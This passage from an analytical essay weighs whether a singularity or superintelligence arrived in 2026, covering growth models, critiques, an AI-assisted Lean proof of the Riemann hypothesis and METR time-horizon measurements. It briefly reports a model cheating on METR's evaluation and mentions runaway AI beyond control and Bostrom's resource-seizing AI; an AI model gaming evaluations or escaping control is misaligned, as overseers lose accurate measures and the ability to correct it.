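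Yudkowsky pointed out that the modest versions of these claims support each other but the strong versions conflict. Anyone who extends today's trend in computing to 2099 must assume that the world stays predictable after machines become smarter than people, which the event horizon school denies. They must also assume that progress continues at its present pace after much faster minds take over the work, which the intelligence explosion school denies. Someone who announces "the singularity" without saying which school's definition they mean can therefore be right under one definition for reasons that make them wrong under another.

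### From human level to far beyond it

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

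1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

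Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine that follows physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, ought to be able to produce it faster. A critic could reply that the brain depends on something no machine can reproduce, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers considers both unlikely but does not claim to have ruled them out.

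The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Parents already create human-level intelligence, but they can't refine the process until every child is a genius. Simulating a brain has a similar limitation, since a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would be no smarter than the original. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an "extendible" method, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Frontier models come from machine learning, so the premise seems more likely to hold for them than for a simulated brain.

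The third premise, Good's explosion, rests on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if a 10% gain leads only to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total improvement approaches a limit of about 21%. This second case is still recursive self-improvement, because the machines keep designing better machines, but it is not an explosion.

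For Chalmers, the gains would need to stay proportionate for only about fifty steps if a hundredfold increase counts as superintelligence. He also recognizes that the result depends on the scale, since an explosion on one measure of intelligence can look like a slow climb on a logarithmic version of that measure.

The argument can work without a general scale of intelligence, which Riemer and Peter deny that people and machines share. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it. An explosion in programming ability would interest few people if nothing else followed. Chalmers thinks gains in science would more plausibly follow than gains in happiness, and he leaves open how strong these links are. He thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle to a singularity, since people might decide not to build AI+, or AI+ might decide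 not to build its successors.

### When growth reaches infinity

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable results. In the core sense, which he uses himself, it means I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence become infinite at a definite date. An equation can produce such a date only for some types of growth.

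In exponential growth, a quantity x grows in proportion to its present size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = x_0e^{kt}$$

Here x₀ is the starting value, t is time and k is a constant rate. The curve becomes as steep as you like, but x is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, x grows in proportion to its square:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x(t) = \frac{x_0}{1 - kx_0t}$$

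A quantity grows hyperbolically if making it larger also raises its percentage growth rate. The denominator of the fraction shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x₀), where x has no finite value. Both curves in the table start at 1 with k = 0.1 a year, so both initially grow by 10% a year. The last column adds a ceiling of 1,000 to the hyperbolic curve by multiplying its growth rate by (1 − x/1,000).

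| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 2.72 | No value | 185 |
| 11 | 3.00 | No value | 1,000 |

For the first five years, the curves are so close that noisy data might not distinguish them. The hyperbola then grows fivefold from year 5 to year 9, and tenfold in the next eleven months. Its first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half years, and the third fifteen months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years.

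Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher, described the same pattern for computers in 1985. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the general rule that growth in steps produces a singularity if and only if the durations of the steps add up to a finite time and the gains add up to infinity.

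Both halves of the rule matter. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, infinitely many generations of AI in four years would add only 21% to intelligence, although their speed would become infinite. If each new model takes at least a week to train, however clever its designers, neither intelligence nor speed becomes infinite at any date. A rising growth rate is also not enough to establish a singularity in the strict sense. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) distinguishes growth that becomes infinite in finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but becomes infinite only after infinite time.

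Real quantities also run into limits. A computer needs energy and gives off heat, its signals cannot travel faster than light, and any region within reach contains a finite amount of matter. As x approaches such a limit, its growth slows, as in the last column of the table. At year 10, where the pure hyperbola has no value, the limited curve stands at 185. It passes 500 about eighteen days later and then flattens out just below 1,000. An observer would see a few months of very fast growth followed by a plateau. Every measurement would be a finite number, so none could record a literal singularity. An equation that predicts one must stop describing the world by the predicted date.

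Chalmers accepts this but keeps the word, because a process that pushed intelligence to its physical limits would still far exceed human intelligence. That seems reasonable, since people who lived through a thousandfold rise in a year would not care that it was finite. But it also means that "singularity" has no natural threshold in practice, so somebody has to decide how much growth, sustained for how long, counts as one.

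### Is the growth assumption too strong?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on the word "sustained". He grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. He calls such growth "a strong assumption". If growth means the percentage change each year, exponential growth does not count as accelerating, because that percentage stays constant. An example of accelerating growth is a model from Bostrom's 2014 book, in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite at eighteen months.

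His best example is world population, which grew faster than exponentially for part of the twentieth century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to it that reached infinity in 2026. The title of their paper gave the date as Friday 13 November, nine days before Musk's post. The world population that day was a little over eight billion. The curve had fitted the past well, but birth rates fell, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

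He gives several reasons to expect AI to follow the same course. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones cost more. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also limit the whole process. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. He adds that enormous growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess ratings. This point is weaker, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a steady climb in rating is exponential growth in the odds.

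Thorstad is most persuasive when he criticizes Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person does not. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than he was but never designed a computer.

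The best reply accepts that ideas get harder to find and asks how much harder. When AI systems do the research, each improvement also adds research capacity, so two forces pull against each other. A simple equation for the percentage growth rate includes both:

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,\frac{x}{x^{\beta}} = kx^{1-\beta}$$

The x in the numerator is research effort, which rises with the quality of the AI. The denominator is the difficulty of further progress, and β measures how quickly that difficulty rises. If β is 0, growth follows the hyperbola in the table. If β is 0.5, discoveries get harder, but the curve still reaches infinity, in year 20 instead of year 10. Growth is exponential when β is 1 and slower than exponential when β is above 1. Diminishing returns therefore prevent an explosion only if β is 1 or more.

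One of Thorstad's own examples shows how mild diminishing returns to research can be. He reports that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, rising about three-million-fold. These figures imply that β, which measures how quickly returns diminish, was roughly 0.2. The semiconductor industry had to get its extra researchers and money from elsewhere, but an AI that does AI research would supply some of these resources itself.

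This calculation does not show that an explosion is coming. A chip with a thousand times as many transistors does not do the work of a thousand researchers, and better AI may not either. The bottleneck objection also still applies, because experiments and factories take time however capable the researchers are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the picture for software "mixed", but finds some evidence that returns to software research could be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* argues that if software improvements are not enough, AI could still drive an explosion by also improving chip technology and then chip production, though this last feedback loop would be the slowest because it requires building new factories.

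Thorstad's objection succeeds against claims of infinite growth, and against treating a few years of rapid progress as proof of many more. It does not rule out a short burst that multiplies AI's abilities by ten or a hundred before it slows. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, an assessment of the philosophers' criticisms, similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI can do. Neither philosopher's argument can establish whether such a burst has begun, because that requires measurements of feedback in AI research.

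### A singularity that nobody notices

Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" describes the singularity as a gradual process, not an infinity or a sudden burst. In his account, people get used to each wonder and then start to depend on it. He calls the use of current AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

If progress is exponential, as Altman told the podcast a year later, Seth's remark about exponential curves is a problem for Altman's claim. An exponential curve moved forward by ten years is the same curve multiplied by a constant, so no point on it stands out as the singularity. A hyperbola has a fixed date built in, so every point on it is a definite time away from the singularity. Altman would need either a hyperbola or some threshold outside the curve, such as AI taking over its own development. His word "larval" implies that AI had not done so by June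 2025.

The essay also placed humanity "past the event horizon". Bostrom has compared the singularity with an event horizon because a traveller can cross one without noticing. This is accurate for a large enough black hole, where tidal forces at the horizon are weak and no experiment inside the spacecraft would reveal the crossing. A black hole's singularity lies at its centre, in the future of anyone who has crossed the horizon. If the comparison is taken literally, the two phrases Altman used a year apart, "past the event horizon" and "in the singularity", therefore describe different stages.

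A navigator can know that a ship has crossed a black hole's horizon even if nobody aboard notices. Astronomers can work out the black hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars, and the mass gives the size of the horizon, which the navigator can compare with the ship's position. The claim is justified because a well-tested theory connects it to things people have measured. There is no such theory for AI, and Altman's essay offers no measurement that could serve the same purpose as the black hole's mass.

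People can also justify such a claim in hindsight. The first farmers didn't know they had started an agricultural revolution, but historians can still say that they started one. The old FAQ of the Extropians, a technology-minded movement, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. On the curve with a ceiling, that moment comes when x is about 667. It is a real date, but people could identify it only after the slowdown had begun, so the definition doesn't support someone who says in the present tense that the moment has come. Yudkowsky objected that this definition leaves out why the moment matters.

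A gentle singularity could therefore be under way without anyone being able to tell. If Altman means that AI is improving quickly and that people adapt, he is probably right, but the word "singularity" adds nothing to that claim. If he means that humanity can no longer turn back, he needs evidence that people could not stop even if they chose to. Wang's remark in November that "this path is not inevitable" contradicts him. In his essay, Altman also predicts AI with novel insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. These forecasts rely on current trends continuing, but Vinge's singularity is the point at which such forecasts should fail.

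### What an observer could look for

Showing that the singularity has arrived in Good's and Chalmers's sense would require evidence of recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), following Yudkowsky, uses that term only for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. The evidence would be a series of gains, each at least as large as the last and made in no more time, without adding human researchers or buying more chips from outside. Gains that shrink from one generation to the next, as in the 21% example, would count against an intelligence explosion.

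The accelerating progress von Neumann described should show up in economic growth, at least if the technology changes how people live. The sign of a singularity would be a growth rate that keeps rising. An economy that moved from 3% growth a year to 10% and stayed there would be transformed, but its growth would still be exponential, and it would be no closer to a singularity. The pace of technological progress is a related measure, though harder to record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an estimate by Moorhouse and MacAskill that AI is more likely than not to bring at least a century of technological progress in a decade.

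One test of Vinge's limit to prediction is whether well-informed forecasters are getting worse at predicting AI and its effects over a fixed period, such as a year. Their failures would count only if they happened because machines do things people cannot follow, since other events, such as a surprise election result, also upset forecasts. Vinge also wrote of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", which needs separate evidence because how well people can predict something does not determine whether they can stop it. A stock exchange, for example, is hard to predict, but its managers can close it. Evidence about control would come from whether attempts to stop, correct or contain AI systems worked.

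If the singularity means merger with machines in Kurzweil's sense, where people's thinking runs partly on computers connected to their brains, it has not arrived. The brain implants of 2026 help small numbers of paralysed patients move a cursor or speak through a computer, but none adds reasoning that the patient's brain could not do. None of the executives who announced the singularity in 2026 cited implants as evidence. Under a looser meaning that counts anyone who thinks with the help of a machine, people had merged with their computers more than thirty years before Musk's post. Vinge observed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

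## Whether the mathematical results of 2026 show superintelligence

Musk and Wang made their November claims in response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is unusually good evidence in one respect, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can confirm that it is correct. It is harder to say how much of the proof the AI found, or whether an AI that can find such a proof would also surpass people at other kinds of work.

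### What the hypothesis says

Carl Friedrich Gauss found a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the formula gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis is about how large such errors can become.

Primes are connected to the hypothesis by the zeta function, which mathematicians can write either as a sum over all whole numbers or as a product over the primes:

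$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^{s}}=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

Both forms work when s is a complex number whose real part is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to almost all other complex numbers and asked where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 he conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2, which would put them all on one vertical line.

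Each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the ripple from a zero with real part b grows roughly like x^b. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million and x^(3/4) is a billion, so a single zero far off the line could make the estimate much less reliable. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible bound on these errors.

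Computers had already found trillions of zeros on the line and none off it. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. They were surprised that someone had proved it so soon.

### A proof that only computers have read in full

On 20 November Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of computer code, but no conventional paper. The code is a *formal proof*, written in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the code is about 17 million lines long, roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, and that it would be inappropriate to post a huge, unreadable document.

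His note gave an enormous page count for a written version, and journalists repeated it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 23 November he said the page count had been a joke and apologised. The joke did not affect the code.

Lean passes each step of a proof to a small program called the kernel, which accepts only steps that follow from its axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. The kernel could have bugs, but programmers have written separate versions of it in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

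The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the certification. It applied four criteria from a blog post of 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work that put it there, so Alpöge could not have substituted an easier statement of his own.
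2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

The full text, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), adds that two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumption added. The article also explains that the proof covers a generalised hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe, for example,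 how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The proof does not cover every wider version of the conjecture.

The proof could be wrong only if several independently written programs all missed the same error. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not imply doubt about this proof.

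### What mathematicians do not yet understand

A computer can confirm every step of a proof without anyone learning why the theorem is true. Only one of the roughly 175,000 files in the original archive contained any comments. According to Jay, volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, and much of it is established theory that nobody had yet written in Lean.

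On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and another of about 76,000. The length of the original version was therefore a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics was.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, but his 265-page account is incomplete. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of the work on both. By the end of November, no independent human reviewer had checked the whole argument.

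*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero of the zeta function to the right of Riemann's line would conflict with that limit, so there are none. The third uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left, since any zero there would have a mirror image to the right.

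The first stage of the proof constructs objects that are divisible to a very high degree but cannot be large, and it gets its estimates from the conflict between these two properties. A whole number divisible by a thousand, for example, must be either zero or at least a thousand in size. Rubinstein's account connects this construction to elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians had studied for other reasons. Nobody can yet say how much of the method is new or how widely it will apply.

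### Who found the proof

Alpöge says that he chose the problem and the approach, and that Claude did much of the hardest technical work. He wanted to combine two ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. Then, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

He gives one example. The proof uses *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and Claude proposed a chain of about √x of them to handle primes up to x. For primes up to a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected mathematicians to find this astonishing. He also says he has little mastery of the functions in this part of the argument and was partly paraphrasing Claude's summary of it.

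His timeline covers about six weeks, starting on 6 October. He also drew on older human work, especially an argument by the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov. He says he recognised a simple form of Stepanov's idea in one of OpenAI's results.

Unlike the Lean checks, this history depends on trusting Alpöge. He works for the company that sells Claude, and nobody outside it has published the working records. But he has no obvious personal reason to play down his part in solving a problem he had hoped to solve since he was a student. He did not say in his note which version of Claude he used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

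An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August Anthropic published a smaller result about the zeta function. An unreleased research version of Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis and failed, but found this result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The proof came about three months later. Alpöge's steering may explain the difference, but so may a better model or the ideas published in between.

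A second mathematician may have found a proof without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University announced a draft of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. Datta reports that Masullo calls the paper incomplete and released it with gaps because of Alpöge's announcement. If others can repair it, then an unaided person could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and proving it will not meet Altman's standard of a discovery that humans cannot make on their own. If the gaps cannot be repaired, the draft is weak evidence either way, since most attempts on the problem have failed.

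### Six months of results

The proof was the last in a series. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry.

On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it is one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium problems. *Computational Complexity's Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean.

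The credit is disputed. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he had made with Alpöge. Their work built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It finished on 6 September and offered them a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. Critics accused the company of bullying the pair. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

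OpenAI's speed is impressive, but a rumour that somebody has solved a problem gives a team reason to think that a solution is probably within reach and that a large effort is worth the money.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop". Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in it. OpenAI warned that those without a formal proof could contain errors, so fewer results have been verified than the size of the release suggests.

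Together, these results are strong evidence that AI systems can now do mathematics at the highest level, at least when experts choose the problems. Like AlphaGo's victories, though, they are too narrow to meet the usual definitions of superintelligence. Inferring superintelligence from the Riemann proof requires a further argument, such as Wang's.

### Wang's argument

Wang's post makes roughly this case:

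1. The Riemann hypothesis demanded at least as much intelligence as the work in any other field.
2. AI had enough intelligence to help prove it.
3. Therefore, what still keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field is not a lack of intelligence. It is a lack of "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

By "plumbing" he seems to mean the practical work of connecting models to the tools and information that a job requires.

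He also cites a precedent from December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. Wang thought those problems needed more intelligence than most office work, yet the models were still poor at it. Over the next two years, developers supplied the missing knowledge and tools, and the models became much more useful for coding, cybersecurity and general assistance. He expects the same to happen again at a higher level.

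**Did it demand the most intelligence?** Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, replied to Wang by distinguishing between proving conjectures, which are precise statements someone has already made, and creating frameworks, which are sets of concepts that make new statements possible. Riemann created a framework when he turned a question about counting primes into one about the zeros of a function. Alpöge and Claude worked on a conjecture that he had stated 167 years earlier.

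The two kinds of work sometimes overlap. In a March interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. From what Rubinstein has explained so far, the proof contains such a connection. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said a correct, well-understood proof would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics.

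It is too early to call the proof a framework, as the history of a related problem shows. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. His wider conjectures later led Alexander Grothendieck to rebuild much of algebraic geometry. In 1969 Stepanov proved some of the same results with a clever and far more elementary method. Alpöge calls his proof a descendant of Stepanov's, which suggests great ingenuity with existing tools more than a new way of thinking.

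Better evidence would come from other mathematicians using the method on different problems. On 29 November, the group Axiom Math announced an extension to a wider family of zeta functions. Its code compiles but relies on three outside assumptions. Reviewers still have to compare these with the published theorems they are meant to represent.

Wilson's distinction weakens Wang's first premise but does not refute it. Few researchers create a framework, so an AI that could only prove conjectures might still outdo most people at most research. But Wang said that AI would vastly outperform "the best humans" in nearly every field, and many of the best are famous for creating frameworks, as Charles Darwin is for the theory of natural selection.

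The premise is also weak because it ranks all intellectual work on one scale. The Riemann hypothesis is much harder for people than planning a wedding, but it may not be for machines. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Wang's second premise is true if "help" includes what Alpöge describes, but help alone doesn't support the conclusion. If Alpöge's judgement about which ideas to combine was essential, the proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. The model might still lack the ability to pick a promising direction, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

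The best evidence of Claude working with little guidance is Anthropic's report that it produced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "working largely autonomously", and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. Mathematicians had known how to prove the theorem since the 1990s, so Claude was translating and completing an existing argument. This shows that Claude can carry out a huge technical project, but not that it can choose the idea on which a new proof depends. The chain of √x theta lifts suggests that it can sometimes do that too.

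**Are the remaining gaps something other than intelligence?** Mathematics is unusually easy to check. Lean can check a proof of any length, its result is almost certainly correct, and a wrong attempt wastes only computing time. A system can therefore make an enormous number of attempts and keep the few that work. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, a model generated about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words), which Willison estimates would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

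Most work has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A new drug needs years of trials, a couple can't repeat their wedding to find the best plan, and historians still argue about whether past political decisions were wise. In such work, a person has to judge an idea before the results are known. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of that ability, because the checker does much of the evaluation.

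Wang could reply that slow feedback is what he means by "experimentation". That is a fair reading, but it makes the gap very large. Knowing which experiment is worth two years and a hundred million dollars also seems to require intelligence. His precedent doesn't settle the matter, because two of the areas in which models improved after December 2024, coding and cybersecurity, are also fairly easy to check, by seeing whether a program passes its tests or an intruder gets into a system.

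The proof also doesn't show how much of the model's success came from intelligence and how much from existing know-how. Number theorists write down nearly everything they know, so a model trained on their papers starts with most of the field's expertise. By contrast, nurses and factory managers rely on a lot of knowledge that nobody has recorded.

Even if Wang is right about all of this, his argument does not show that superintelligence exists. The usual definitions are based on what a system can do, regardless of why it falls short. A system that would outperform every surgeon if it had the know-how does not yet outperform them. His argument supports his claim that superintelligence "is arriving", but not Musk's claim that it has arrived.

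### A warning sign named in advance

Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from the same proof. In a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in his newsletter thezvi, he called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it as such in advance. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. He compared the news to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, so the material is not an immediate danger, but the same process might soon produce something that is.

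The comparison is well chosen, because most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done by the time it reaches 15%. However, it assumes that better mathematics leads to general superintelligence in the way that further enrichment is known to lead to weapons-grade material, and nobody knows whether that is true.

Miners used canaries because carbon monoxide affects the birds before it affects people. A warning sign has to come before the danger, so if the Riemann proof is a good warning sign, it is a reason to think that dangerous AI may be close, and it would be a mistake to cite it as proof that such AI is already here. LeCun's reply to Musk about driving has little force against Yudkowsky because an AI that cannot yet drive a car could still be a warning of one that can do almost everything.

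Naming a sign in advance prevents people from choosing their evidence afterwards. AI companies announce the problems their models solve and say less about the ones their models fail to solve. After the earlier results, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, a sceptic could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is less plausible when the problem was already the best-known target.

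It is less certain how clearly anyone had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined an AI that converts the solar system into computing equipment to prove the hypothesis. He was illustrating how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, and any very hard problem would have worked as the example. Yudkowsky's own post of 22 December 2024 comes closer. After a large advance on mathematics tests that month, he asked readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the hypothesis, and told them to feel that way now because the news was bound to come.

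An apparent sign of superintelligence can also be misleading. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything but chess, although many people had thought that this would require something like general intelligence. Claude is a much more general system, so the Riemann proof is a better sign than Deep Blue's victory was. How much better depends partly on how specialised the training and tools behind the proof were, and Alpöge's note does not describe them.

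How far the proof should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it was if dangerous AI is near than if it is not. Suppose someone put the chance of dangerous AI within a few years at 20%. If they thought the proof four times as likely in that case as in the other, they should now put the chance at 50%. If they thought it only twice as likely, they should put it at about 33%.

Anyone who already expected the proof in 2026 has less reason to change their estimate. Mowshowitz says that the timing surprised him but that his views mostly stayed the same, because the year's earlier results had already changed them.

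## How broadly AI systems exceed people

The Riemann proof shows what AI can do in one subject, but most definitions of ASI require it to outperform people in nearly all subjects. Outside mathematics, testers usually need human competitors to measure this, and a system that beats beginners may still lose to professionals.

### Long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurement. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to finish it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. This length is human working time, so a model with a 16-hour horizon may do the work much faster.

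AI models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length, or horizon, at which the success rate falls to 50% or 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the first half of 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The writer Ramez Naam gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

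These two points give a rough estimate of the task length at which the model would succeed 95% of the time. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at 4 hours, so on this curve the odds are inversely proportional to task length. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which would need a task one-nineteenth as long as 16 hours, or about 50 minutes. The true figure could be lower, because 16 hours is only a minimum for the 50% horizon, and a higher value would make the curve flatter.

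Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points out that there are no published results for 95% or 99%. How much this matters depends on the work. A programmer who can easily test each attempt can use a tool that fails half the time, but a hospital pharmacy can't.

The longest estimates are unreliable because METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so one lucky success changes the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points. METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. She was writing about Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimate of 12 hours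 had an interval of 5.3 to 66. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert links to cheating by the model.

Estimates of shorter horizons are more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

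On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a new assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that uses much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same article gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, slightly shorter than the four months of the earlier trend.

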